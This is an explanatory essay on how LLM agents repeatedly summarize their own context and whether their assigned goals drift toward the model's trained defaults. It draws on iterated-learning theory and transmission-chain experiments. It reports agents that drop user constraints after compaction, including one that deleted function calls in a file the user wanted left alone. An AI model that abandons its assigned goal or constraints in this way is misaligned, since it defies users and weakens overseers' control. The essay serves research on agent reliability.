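# Repeated self-summarization in language model agents and whether it pulls their goals toward trained defaults

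## How an agent comes to rewrite its own memory

Repeated self-summarization lets a language model work on a task that outgrows the amount of text the model can read at once. When the record of the work gets too long, the model writes a summary, the software around the model removes the record from view, and the work continues from the summary. On a long job this happens many times, and each summary draws on the one before it. The agent's memory then comes to resemble a story that people retell in turn, each from the last person's version. Researchers who study such retellings know that a story can shift toward a form that many tellers favor, as well as get shorter. Whether an agent's goal can shift in the same way, toward what its model does by default, matters because people now leave agents to work alone for hours.

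### The loop and the window

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model reads the task, picks an action such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result and picks the next action. Software called the scaffold keeps the loop going, runs the model's tools, stores the history and determines when to shorten it. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and the open-source programs OpenCode and Pi are scaffolds for agents that write software. The model keeps nothing between calls, so at every step the scaffold resends the history: the user's requests, the model's earlier replies and the tool results. All of this has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

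Most of the history is tool output. In the sample session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a page of the Claude Code manual, the opening request to fix a login bug takes up 45 tokens, the first source file the agent reads takes up 2,400, and one run of the test suite adds 1,200 more. Larger windows only delay the problem. Several of Anthropic's current models can read a million tokens, but Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that runs average several hundred thousand tokens on tests in which an agent rebuilds a program from scratch or trains a small language model. Models also become less accurate as their input grows, even when it still contains everything relevant, so many scaffolds shorten the history well before the window is full, as Chen, Pan and colleagues note in *Slipstream* (2026).

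### One compaction, step by step

Compaction means replacing an agent's earlier history with something shorter so that the agent can keep working. In self-summarization, the usual kind, the model itself writes the summary it will continue from.

After each of the model's turns, the scaffold counts the tokens in use and compares the total with a threshold. Salle and colleagues put this threshold at 90 to 95 percent of the context window in most scaffolds. UK AISI's *Compaction*, from the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, gives a default of 90 percent. Anthropic's *Compaction*, written for developers who call Claude models from their own programs, instead gives a threshold of 150,000 tokens, which a developer can lower to 50,000.

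Once the history passes the threshold, the scaffold sends the model a summarization prompt. In OpenCode, Salle and colleagues used a prompt that lists what to cover: work done so far, work in progress, files involved, next steps, important technical decisions with their reasons, and "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist". Pi's prompt has fixed headings for the goal, constraints and preferences, progress, key decisions, next steps and critical context. Anthropic's default prompt for developers is looser and has no separate item for the user's constraints. It contains a notice that the summary will replace the raw history, followed by a request for "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc."

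The model has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the rest of the job will require, so its summary is partly a prediction, as Woolford and Suzuki (2026) describe it in *Wait...what was I doing?*. More relevant here, they note that the summary is also a new text. It restates the agent's situation in another voice, and this can change which questions look settled and how much caution seems necessary. The summarizer may also lack the full record, since Pi withholds the model's earlier reasoning from it.

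Then the scaffold discards the history and opens a fresh context. In OpenCode, the new context contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue. In its sample session, Anthropic assumes a summary about 12 percent as long as the conversation it replaces. The agent no longer has the complete tool outputs or the intermediate reasoning. It bases its next action on the summary, and no error message appears if the summary is wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that the agent's later steps then fit the faulty summary, so its behavior doesn't provide an independent check on it.

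Eventually the window fills again. The context now has the first summary near the top, followed by the work done since, and the second summary has to cover both without the original conversation. According to Pi's *Compaction Reference*, the scaffold passes the previous summary to the model as material for the next one. Inspect looks for an existing summary and summarizes only from that point forward. A rule missing from the first summary will therefore be missing from the second, unless the agent comes across it again elsewhere. Salle and colleagues found rules already missing at the first compaction. When they set the threshold at 160,000 tokens, two OpenAI models compacted 15 and 28 times per run on average.

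Some methods shorten the history without rewording it. A scaffold can clear old tool results and keep only the record of each call, or it can use a fixed rule to keep or cut messages by type and position. These methods also lose information, but they don't retell anything, so the comparison with a story applies to them only weakly.

Agents also keep notes on disk, which carry lessons from one job to another, whereas a compaction summary lets a single job continue past the limit of the context window. Claude Code stores a file of notes from earlier sessions, such as build commands that worked and mistakes to avoid, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it when a new session starts. An agent can also consolidate its memory by turning many stored experiences into a few general notes. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a user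 who corrects the date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1. The agent might consolidate these episodes into one line stating that the user prefers day before month. That line omits when the corrections happened, but it is useful if the rule is right.

### What escapes the rewriting

The system prompt normally sits outside the message history, so compaction leaves it alone. Beyond that, scaffolds differ a good deal.

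| Scaffold | What else stays or returns word for word | What the summary replaces |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, as Salle and colleagues ran it | Nothing from the conversation | The whole conversation, including the user's first message |
| Inspect | The input messages that set the task | The conversation after them |
| Pi | The latest stretch, about 20,000 tokens by default | Everything before that stretch |
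| Claude Code | The project's main instruction file, the notes from earlier sessions, up to five recently changed files | The conversation |

Developers can change these arrangements. Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, for example, describes how to keep the last few turns word for word and summarize only the older ones.

An anchor is a text that the agent rereads unchanged in every round. The system prompt is the clearest example. In Claude Code, the project's main instruction file is also an anchor, because the scaffold reloads it from disk after each compaction. Claude Code also lets users write rules that apply only to certain folders. These can look just as permanent to the user who wrote them, but they lack this protection. Such a rule enters the message history when the agent opens a matching file. Compaction then summarizes it along with everything else, and the rule is reloaded only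 when the agent opens a matching file again.

The agent's work is usually safe as well. Code, data and test results are saved on disk, and an agent that has lost track of its progress can open the files to see how far it got. Salle and colleagues think compaction looks harmless on many standard tests because the goal stays fixed and the progress is in the files.

Other information may exist only in the history. For example, a user might type "do not delete anything until I confirm" in the middle of a session. This is a side constraint, an instruction about how the agent may do a task, and no file contains it. The history may also be the only record of the reasons for a decision. The code shows which of two designs the agent chose but seldom why it rejected the other, and an agent without that reason may well try the rejected design again.

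### Stories passed from person to person

Long before there were language models, psychologists studied this kind of copying with transmission chains, in which each member receives the previous member's version of something and passes on their own version, as in the children's game of telephone. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač et al., 2024) traces the design to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who introduced it in 1932. The design is useful because small changes add up, so a bias too slight to notice in a single retelling can become obvious after ten.

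Cultural attraction theory, which grew out of the anthropologist Dan Sperber's work in the 1980s, describes what such chains do. According to the theory, people tend to make some changes more often than others when they pass something on, and over many retellings those changes move a story toward more stable forms, called attractors. An attractor is a state that a repeated process moves toward from many different starting points, so one story ending up in a particular form is not enough to show that the form is an attractor.

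Perez and colleagues built chains of this kind out of language models and wrote the process as textᵢ₊₁ = LLM(task, textᵢ). The model receives a fixed task and the last text, and its output becomes the next text. An agent's summaries have more inputs, and the rule for them could be written as Sₖ₊₁ = LLM(prompt, Sₖ, Wₖ, A), where Sₖ is the current summary, Wₖ is the work since the agent received it, and A stands for any anchors. If Wₖ and A were empty, the agent would be playing the telephone game, but they rarely are.

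Unlike a storyteller in a chain, the agent can correct a mistake through its new work. If the summary records a bug as fixed and the test still fails, the agent finds out. But the agent also uses the summary to choose its work, so Wₖ depends on Sₖ. Du describes this as a feedback loop in which decisions determine what goes into memory and memory shapes later decisions. In one failure that Chen and colleagues collected, the agent was supposed to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another, but the summary recorded this as an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent did so and the tests failed, but by then both files matched the faulty summary, so rereading them could no longer reveal what the user had wanted.

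Anchors reduce drift, since a storyteller who could reread the original before each retelling would be less likely to stray from it. The third difference makes drift more likely. In a chain of people, one person's habits may offset another's. In ordinary self-summarization, the same model writes and reads every summary, so any habit it has can affect the text again in each round. The model may also fail to detect a gap in a summary, because it is inclined to fill the gap when reading just as it would have when writing.

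### Lost, wandering or pulled

This leaves open what happens to an assigned goal, the objective that a user or developer gave the agent for this run. Suppose a user asks an agent to plan a school canteen's menus for a year at the lowest possible cost. If the same model aims for balanced nutrition when told only to plan the menus, then balanced nutrition is its trained default, which is what the model does when nothing in its context tells it otherwise.

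The goal can be lost. After twenty compactions, the summary reads "plan the canteen menus; weeks 1 to 30 done" and doesn't mention cost. The goal can also drift at random. It might become the least food waste in one run and the shortest cooking time in another, but still be cost in a third. Most runs would change the goal, but a hundred of them would show no common direction. Finally, the goal can move consistently toward the default. Run after run, the summaries come to describe nutritious menus, even when the user originally wanted quick or adventurous dishes. Balanced nutrition would be an attractor only in this last case.

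A single run is not enough to distinguish these possibilities. If the agent ends up planning nutritious menus, its summaries may have shifted toward nutrition little by little, or they may have wandered there by chance. They may also have dropped the word "cost" in the third round without ever mentioning nutrition, and the model then fell back on its default when it next had to plan a week. The menus would look the same in each case. Researchers need to read the summaries as well as watch the behavior, and to start many runs from different goals.

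The usual terms blur the distinction between losing information and drifting in a particular direction. Du uses "summarization drift" for a history that grows more generic with each pass, which suggests a direction, but his example is a hypothetical agent that loses the instruction never to call the production database directly. Loss is also the first explanation to rule out, because Chen and colleagues traced about nine in ten of the compaction failures in their tests to something the summary had left out.

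## Why repeated lossy copying can converge on the copier's assumptions

When a summary leaves out the goal, the model that reads it next must still pursue some goal. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) covers only the omission, which further compactions cannot repair. An older theory, iterated learning, addresses what replaces the missing information. Linguists and psychologists developed it to explain how languages change when each generation learns from the one before. Its central result is that, under strict conditions, a long chain of learners ends up reflecting the learners' prior assumptions, regardless of what the first one learned.

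### A chain that forgets its starting point

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved this for learners who follow Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Each learner begins with a prior, p(h), which gives the probability of every hypothesis h before the learner has seen any data. The hypotheses in the paper are languages, but for an agent they could be the goals it might have. The learner then receives data d, such as a few sentences or a summary, and works out how probable those data would be under each hypothesis, p(d|h). Bayes' rule combines the two:

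p(h|d) = p(d|h) p(h) / p(d)

Here p(d) is the probability of the data, averaged over all the hypotheses. The learner then picks a hypothesis at random, with probability p(h|d), and produces new data from it. The next learner has the same prior and sees only the new data.

The prior is the long-run distribution because the chain leaves it unchanged. Suppose that at some round the chance of finding a learner with hypothesis h is exactly p(h). The data from that round then have the overall probabilities p(d), and the next learner arrives at h with probability

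Σ p(h|d) p(d) = Σ p(d|h) p(h) = p(h),

where the sums run over all possible data. The first step is Bayes' rule. The second holds because the probabilities of everything that h could produce add up to one. The next learner therefore has hypothesis h with probability p(h) again, and so does every learner after that.

A chain that starts elsewhere moves toward this distribution if it is ergodic, meaning that it can get from any hypothesis to any other in some number of rounds and does not cycle through them on a fixed schedule. Its distance from the prior shrinks by about the same factor each round. Griffiths and Kalish explain intuitively that the first learner's data are a single piece of evidence, while the prior acts again on every learner.

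This procedure is Gibbs sampling, which statisticians already used to sample from a joint distribution of two quantities when sampling it directly is hard. They hold one quantity fixed and draw the other, then swap, repeatedly. In iterated learning the quantities are d and h, and the joint distribution is p(d|h) p(h). Each learner completes one cycle by drawing h given d and then d given h. Statisticians value the method because the samples eventually stop depending on the starting point, but in an agent's memory that starting point is the user's instruction.

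The theorem describes a large collection of chains. A single chain never stops moving between hypotheses, and late in the process it spends about a tenth of its time at any hypothesis with prior probability 0.1.

Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) confirmed the prediction in an experiment where people learned the relationship between two variables from the previous participant's answers. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that the answers converged on a rising straight line within four generations, whichever relationship the researchers started with.

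### Two goals and an imperfect summary

An example with invented numbers shows how fast this can happen. Suppose an agent that plans a school canteen's menus can have only two goals: the assigned goal of lowest cost and the trained default of balanced nutrition. The model's prior is 0.1 for lowest cost and 0.9 for balanced nutrition. Each summary states the agent's current goal correctly with probability 0.9 and otherwise states the other goal. After each compaction, the model reads the summary and samples a goal from the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

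The agent starts with lowest cost as its goal, and the summary names that goal nine times in ten. When it does, the weight for lowest cost is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the weight for nutrition is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the model picks each goal half the time. One time in ten, the summary names nutrition by mistake, and the model then picks lowest cost with probability 1/82. The agent therefore still has its assigned goal after the first round with probability 0.45. An agent that has switched to nutrition switches back about 6 percent of the time in each round. Repeating the calculation gives a probability for lowest cost of 0.24 after two rounds and 0.15 after three, and it approaches 0.1, the model's prior for that goal. If the agent had started with nutrition, the probability of lowest cost would rise from 0 toward the same 0.1.

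With a fidelity of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the assigned goal lasts much longer and still has a probability of about 0.40 after ten rounds. But the end point remains 0.1. Griffiths and Kalish's formula for two hypotheses explains why. In the long run,

share of A = (rate of switching from B to A) / (rate from B to A + rate from A to B).

Better summaries make both kinds of switch rarer, and for a Bayesian sampler they do so in proportion, so the ratio stays the same.

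This holds when summary quality stays constant. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, showed that a chain of learners can preserve what it was first taught if each learner trains slightly longer than the one before. An agent would similarly need its summaries to become steadily more informative about the goal, which is hard when each summary must cover more work and still fit in the same context window.

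### Rereading the original

Rereading the original instruction affects which goal the agent ends up with. Suppose the agent takes on the assigned goal with certainty whenever it rereads the instruction. If it rereads in every round, it always keeps the goal. If it rereads in a randomly chosen half of the rounds, at fidelity 0.9, it has the assigned goal about 66 percent of the time in the long run. Strict alternation raises this to about 73 percent, because the agent never goes two rounds in a row without the instruction. Rereading in one round out of ten gives only 24 percent.

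Once there is an anchor, the long-run figure also depends on the quality of the summaries. At fidelity 0.99, rereading in half the rounds raises that figure from 66 to 92 percent. Each rereading restarts the chain, so only the losses since the last rereading matter, and good summaries lose little over a few rounds.

The calculation favors anchors because it assumes that the instruction is clear and that the model follows it over a summary that contradicts it. Real anchors may not meet both conditions.

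### Learners that pick the likeliest hypothesis

The result also depends on the sampling step. Griffiths and Kalish also analyzed a learner that always picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. In the canteen example, this learner behaves in two very different ways.

At fidelity 0.8, when the summary names lowest cost as the goal, lowest cost gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and nutrition gets 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The model picks nutrition even when the summary is right, so it drops the assigned goal at the first compaction and never returns to it. At fidelity 0.99, the weights are 0.099 and 0.009, so the model follows whichever goal the summary names, and only a mistaken summary can change the goal. Such mistakes are equally common in both directions, so the chain slowly approaches an even split between the two goals, even though the prior favors nutrition by nine to one.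 The model switches from one behavior to the other at a fidelity of 0.9.

| How the model picks a goal | Fidelity | After 1 round | After 3 | After 10 | After 28 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Samples | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Takes the likeliest | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the likeliest | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

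The table gives the probability that the agent still has, or has again, its assigned goal. Twenty-eight rounds is the higher of Salle and colleagues' two per-run averages, so a real agent may stop well before this probability reaches its long-run value.

The even split disappears once some summaries mention no goal. Given such a summary, a learner that picks the most likely hypothesis always chooses the default. If one summary in twenty omits the goal and the rest have a fidelity of 0.99, Griffiths and Kalish's formula gives the assigned goal a long-run share of 14 percent. The figure would be the same if the prior favored nutrition by only 60 to 40. A slight preference can therefore have as large an effect as a strong one, because either is enough to decide the choice when a summary omits the goal.

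In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths demonstrated this amplification with a model of grammar. A language in their model assigns four meanings to four classes, roughly as a real language assigns verbs to ways of forming the past tense. A regular language puts all four meanings in one class. The prior favored a given regular language over a given fully irregular one by only 1.7 to 1, and the four regular languages together had a prior probability of about 2 percent. When each learner saw ten examples and chose the most probable language, the regular languages made up 58 percent of the long-run distribution. With three examples per learner, they made up 84 percent.

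For learners that sample a hypothesis, the number of examples does not affect the end point. For learners that choose the most likely hypothesis, fewer examples exaggerate the bias more, and by analogy shorter summaries could do the same to an agent. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) add that natural selection may have little effect on the strength of a bias when even a weak bias has such large effects. The later review *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes that the strength of a bias may be unrelated to how strongly it shows up in the world's languages. Likewise, if many agent runs ended at the same goal, we could infer which goal the model favors but not how strongly.

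### Language models as the learners

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran such chains on OpenAI's GPT-4. In one task, they gave GPT-4 the current age of a random man and asked how long he would live. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and GPT-4 received that age in a fresh prompt. Other tasks covered the running times of films, the reigns of pharaohs and the strength of causes. Each experiment had 100 chains of 12 rounds.

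The chains converged within 1 to 11 rounds. Lifespans took two, cake baking times three and film earnings eleven. The final distributions mostly resembled those from similar experiments with people. To test whether GPT-4 really uses the assumptions they had found, Zhu and Griffiths used them to predict its answers to separate questions about causes. The results gave only modest support for this. The prior from the chains gave a higher correlation than a flat prior in both settings, but its typical error was slightly smaller than the flat prior's in one (0.19 against 0.21) and slightly larger in the other (0.27 against 0.26).

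In the coin task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten flips and estimated how many heads would come up in a hundred, and a program used that estimate to generate the next ten flips. Surprisingly, most chains ended with an estimated proportion of heads near 0 or 1, as if GPT-4 expected coins to land on the same side nearly every time.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers another explanation. If the model has almost no prior and simply repeats the proportion it sees, seven heads in ten become 70 in a hundred. The next ten flips might give eight heads or six. The proportion stays the same on average, but within each chain it changes at random until it reaches ten heads or none, and then it stays there. The fraction of chains that end at all heads equals the starting proportion. Cui and Yu call the result a "false prior". The random drift looks like a pull because every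 chain ends at one of the two extremes.

Cui and Yu proposed varying the starting point to see whether the final distribution changes. They tested six models at a temperature of 1, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. On the coin task, GPT-4o mini's end point depended on the start, in line with the drift calculation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku produced the same distribution from every start, centered on a fair coin. GPT-4o nearly always ended at all heads, and Cui and Yu traced this to its avoidance of the answer "zero heads", which kept it from ending at the other extreme. On the lifespan task, all six models converged to similar distributions from every start.

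GPT-4o mini therefore drifted on one task and converged on another. Cui and Yu did not rerun the original GPT-4, so their explanation of Zhu and Griffiths's coin results is plausible but unproven. Their test can still be applied directly to agents, because agent runs can start from different assigned goals.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* that if each learner in a chain takes the most likely hypothesis, the chain converges on a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior. Griffiths and Kalish's analysis is more cautious. In it, the chain keeps some spread around the favored hypotheses, and with two goals and no silent summaries it splits evenly. Ren and colleagues' claim is best read as an approximation for cases where the evidence is too weak to outweigh the prior.

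Experiments by Ren and colleagues fit that reading. Four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, had to guess which objects switch on a light. In each round a model saw a few examples, wrote down a rule and used the rule to produce examples for the next round. There were 243 possible rules, and over the rounds the model's probabilities concentrated on very few of them. Ren and colleagues then planted a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding a sentence to the prompt about turning off the screen after the experiment, which made rules with the screen off more likely. When the examples provided little evidence against this bias, it came to dominate in five of six versions of the prompt. It spread less easily when the evidence was stronger.

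Another version of the experiment in effect tested an anchor. The models began with eight examples, and some checked each new rule against those examples before passing anything on. For an older version of GPT-3.5, the final rule explained an average of 4.8 of the original examples without checking, 7.0 when the model checked its own rule, and 7.7 when an external program checked it. But the original examples did not determine whether the screen should be off or have no settled effect. On that point, checking by the program did not weaken the bias in any of the four models, and the biased answer became more common in three of them. Rereading the original protects only what it specifies, so an instruction to plan cheap menus would not stop an agent from drifting on a matter the user never mentioned.

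Ren and colleagues also tested a preference they had not introduced themselves. They had a model repeatedly invent acronyms, each time from its own previous batch of 20. The share of acronyms that were common words began between 10 and 50 percent and ended between 44 and 98 percent. When the researchers passed on only uncommon ones, the share ended between 22 and 50 percent. *Searching for Structure* (2024) likewise found that artificial vocabularies became easier to learn as language models passed them on, and attributed this to the amplification of weak biases.

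These experiments concern numbers, rules and words, and none gave a model a goal to pursue. More recently, *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) brought chains closer to agents' work by measuring how well the chains pass on knowledge of a task whose true rules the researchers know. Its controls separate knowledge lost along the chain from knowledge lost in a single message.

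### Where an agent's memory departs from the theory

The theorem assumes that each learner sees only the previous learner's output. An agent also learns from its new work, and when new evidence enters in every round, the prior alone no longer determines the end point. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) simulates learners that combine a compressed message from their predecessor with an observation of their own. When the messages could carry very little information, beliefs moved toward the middle of the possible range, which helped when the truth lay near the middle. Similarly, a pull toward a default does no harm when the user wants the default. The theory fits an agent best for information that exists only in the summary, because new work provides hardly any evidence about it.

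A Bayesian learner also weights its data by their known reliability. A language model that reads "the goal is lowest cost" may well accept the statement without discounting it. Its preferences would then affect the copied goal only through mistakes it makes when writing and gaps it fills when reading. Zhu and Griffiths list the assumption that models behave as approximately Bayesian learners as a limitation of their method.

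The formula for two goals does not need this assumption. It needs only the two rates of switching, which researchers could measure directly. If rewriting turned lowest cost into nutrition in 5 percent of rounds and nutrition into lowest cost in 0.5 percent, the assigned goal, lowest cost, would end up with a share of 9 percent, however the model reasoned. If both rates were 5 percent, there would be no net pull toward either goal. Perez and colleagues also do not use a prior. They use regression to estimate an attractor's position and strength.

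The prior may also change between rounds. The planted sentence about the screen shows that a prompt can shift it, so a system prompt that names the assigned goal may make that goal more likely before the model reads any summary. Some scaffolds could also use one model to write summaries and another to act on them. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reports that in earlier simulations of chains with mixed learners, the stronger biases tended to prevail, though indirectly.

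Finally, a chain can get stuck. In *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022), BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, rewrote sentences one word at a time. Some chains repeated the same sentence for 5,000 passes. A phrase such as "Papua New Guinea" rarely changes when the model can replace only one word at a time, and the researchers had to add a small chance of starting over from blanks. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), Geng, Mohamed and colleagues found that repeated rephrasing either settles into a few recurring sentences or keeps producing new ones, depending partly on the first sentence. Where the start still matters, the chain has not converged in the theorem's sense, and a stable summary may be stable only because the model copies it word for word. Such copying would preserve an assigned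 goal if it began before the goal was lost.

### How this differs from model collapse

Model collapse is the progressive degradation of models trained on the output of earlier models. As in compaction, each generation learns from the last, but model collapse changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the model permanently loses the ability to produce rare events. Compaction leaves the weights unchanged. An agent that has lost its goal after thirty summaries still has all its abilities and the same trained default, and it can reread the original instruction and continue. Zhu and Griffiths point out that their chains avoid collapse because the weights don't change.

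The two processes can nonetheless involve similar biases. Guo and colleagues trained two models over ten generations, restarting from the original weights each time so that only the text carried changes forward. A measure of how systematically sentence structure follows meaning rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping the passages that scored best on reading tasks prevented the decline, but keeping a random selection of the same size did not. Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias Amplification* that a political bias in the older GPT-2 kept growing under retraining even when they curbed collapse, and that different sets of neurons accounted for the two effects. An agent's summaries could therefore become more biased each round while remaining fluent and varied, with no visible decline in quality to warn the user.

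## What happens to a text passed through a chain of models

Researchers can test for a pull by passing many different texts through chains of models and checking whether the results become alike. Perez and colleagues did this in their telephone-game study, and their measure of attraction works for any property of a text that a program can score.

### Fifty rounds of retelling

Perez and colleagues started with 20 human-written scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments, which varied widely in tone, difficulty and length. They used six older models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, a small and a large version of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mixtral. In each chain, one model repeated one task for 50 rounds. The task was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. They ran every combination of text, model and task five times, which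 produced 1,800 chains.

Programs then scored the texts on four properties. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a text is to be rude or disrespectful. Positivity is a score from −1 to 1 based on the emotional tone of the words. Difficulty is an estimate of the years of schooling a reader needs, based on sentence length and the share of long words. Length is the number of characters.

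One starting text was a furious letter to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. When GPT-3.5 repeatedly continued it, the chain ended with a loving farewell to a dead friend. When the model instead took inspiration from each version, the chain ended with general advice about authentic relationships. Only the rephrasing chain kept the complaints about Vietnam and the lack of an apology, though it lost the insults and quotations. Its purpose also shifted a little, from denying that the two were friends to announcing a need to end the friendship.

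### Measuring the pull

For each property, model and task, Perez and colleagues had 100 chains. They compared each chain's final score with the score of its starting text and fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value

Here I is the intercept and s is the slope. A slope of 0 means that the final score doesn't depend on the starting score at all. The method then assumes that another 50 rounds would change the scores according to the same line. If s is between −1 and 1, applying the line again and again leads to the one value x that it leaves unchanged. Solving x = I + s × x gives the position of the attractor:

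x = I / (1 − s)

Perez and colleagues define the attractor's strength as 1 − s.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that texts starting at a positivity of −0.8 end at 0.2 on average, and texts starting at 0.8 end at 0.6. The slope is 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25 and the intercept is 0.4. The strength of the attractor is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and its position is 0.4 / 0.75, or about 0.53. Another 50 rounds would bring the two groups to 0.45 and 0.55. The gap between them shrinks from 1.6 to 0.4 and then to 0.1.

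The strength measures the combined pull of 50 rounds, so it can be high even if each round pulls only slightly. If the pull in this example were equal in every round, each round would close less than 3 percent of the remaining distance to the attractor. An agent that compacted 28 times would close a little over half of the original distance. Perez and colleagues tested their method by fitting the line to only the first 10 rounds and comparing the predicted attractors with the scores after 50. The predictions matched the scores reasonably well by eye.

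A straight line can represent only one attractor, but with both Llama models, positivity gathered around two values. If half of all chains ended at −0.9 and half at 0.9, whatever their starting text, the slope would be 0, and the method would indicate an attractor of maximum strength at 0, where no text had ended up. If instead texts starting at −0.8 ended at −0.9, and texts starting at 0.8 ended at 0.9, the slope would be 1.125, and the method would indicate no attractor although there were two.

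A flat line could also result from random drift rather than a pull. If chains wandered until they could be anywhere on the scale, their final scores would no longer depend on the start, and the method would again indicate a strong attractor. The spread of the final scores separates the two cases, since drift would leave them scattered across the scale. Toxicity scores instead collected quickly in a narrow peak near zero, which clearly points to a pull.

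### More freedom, more attraction

Every combination of property, model and task had a slope that implied an attractor. The attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. The estimated difference in strength between continuing and rephrasing was between 0.22 and 0.42.

These tasks differ in more than how much freedom they allow, so Perez and colleagues ran another test with the small Llama model, keeping the task the same but asking for changes that ranged from "very minor" to "radical". For every property except length, attraction grew as the model was given more freedom to make changes. They suggest that the wording of the request mainly restricts changes in meaning, so a model asked for minor changes can still write more or less.

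Toxicity had a stronger attractor than the other three properties. The evidence that models have different end points is weaker. End points appeared to differ between models for several properties, but the statistical analysis confirmed a difference only for positivity, where the small Llama model ended lower than four of the other five. When Mistral 7B and the small Llama model took turns in a chain, the attractor was often, but not always, between their separate attractors. A developer who uses one model to write summaries and another to act on them therefore can't reliably predict the combined attractor by averaging the two models' own.

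Fine-tuning, the further training that makes a model follow instructions, moved some of the attractors. Perez and colleagues compared Mixtral and the large Llama model before and after this training. Afterward, the chains tended toward shorter and more difficult texts, and the pull toward low toxicity was stronger. But a trained default can come from any stage of training. The position of the toxicity attractor hardly moved, so the models already tended toward polite text before fine-tuning.

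The result of one round often didn't predict the result of many. In most conditions, scores after repeated rounds differed clearly from those after the first, especially in the freer tasks. For one starting text in the inspiration task, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than the small Llama model's after one round but much more toxic by the ninth. Developers who compare models by the quality of one summary could likewise misjudge which will do better over many. The text can also change suddenly, as when Mistral 7B went from 12 hashtags to 283 in a single round of a chain about making Chinese chess accessible.

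Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had earlier studied which kinds of content survive retelling. According to Perez and colleagues, that study found that model chains had biases similar to people's, favoring gender stereotypes, social information, threats and negative events. *Searching for Structure* identifies the model as GPT-3.5, the same family that turned the furious letter into a loving farewell. The two results are compatible, because a model can preserve the bad news in a story and still write warmly when it is free to invent. But they show that a bias found with one task and measure may not predict the direction of change with another.

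### Cycles, wandering and translation

Rephrasing seems the safest of the three tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) later studied it more closely in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, where eight models paraphrased 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. The models soon began alternating between two versions. GPT-4o mini, for example, switched between describing the US Senate's filibuster as a safeguard that stops 51 senators from "dominating" the minority and as a protection that stops them from "overpowering" it.

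Wang and colleagues measured how closely repeated paraphrasing returns to earlier wording by comparing each text with the one from two rounds before. A score of 1 means the two are identical. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. They attribute this to the fact that a paraphrase has to differ from the text the model is given, and the version before that text is a likely wording that does differ. When they required each new text to differ from the previous two, the models fell into a three-step cycle instead of a two-step one, which fits this explanation.

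The cycles persisted at higher temperatures and when Wang and colleagues changed the prompt or the model between rounds. Part of the regularity may come from their procedure. In each round they generated ten paraphrases and continued from the most probable one, much like the learner that always picks the most likely hypothesis. Continuing from a randomly chosen paraphrase weakened the cycles.

However, each sentence had its own stable cycle, so different starting texts did not converge. The sentence about the filibuster stayed about the filibuster, and models with stronger cycles tended to preserve meaning better. If an agent's summaries followed the same pattern, they would keep rewording its goal without changing what it meant.

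Sampling can keep a chain from settling at all. Geng and colleagues found that chains soon repeated themselves when the model always chose the most likely next word. With ordinary sampling, 66 to 76 percent of GPT-4o mini chains, depending on the source of the text, still produced new sentences in the last 50 of 500 rounds. Geng and colleagues counted only exact repeats, while Wang and colleagues measured similarity, so this result and the two-step cycles conflict less than they appear to. Alternating GPT-4o mini with the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash produced a mixture of new and repeated sentences.

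Repeated translation also tends to settle into a cycle. Of the five tasks that Wang and colleagues compared, translating paragraphs back and forth between two languages had the highest cycle score, 0.87. A stable translation can still be wrong, because an error that enters before the cycle begins will repeat. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), a study of agents that relay facts about a task, cites Mohamed and colleagues (2025) for the finding that chains of translations distort information.

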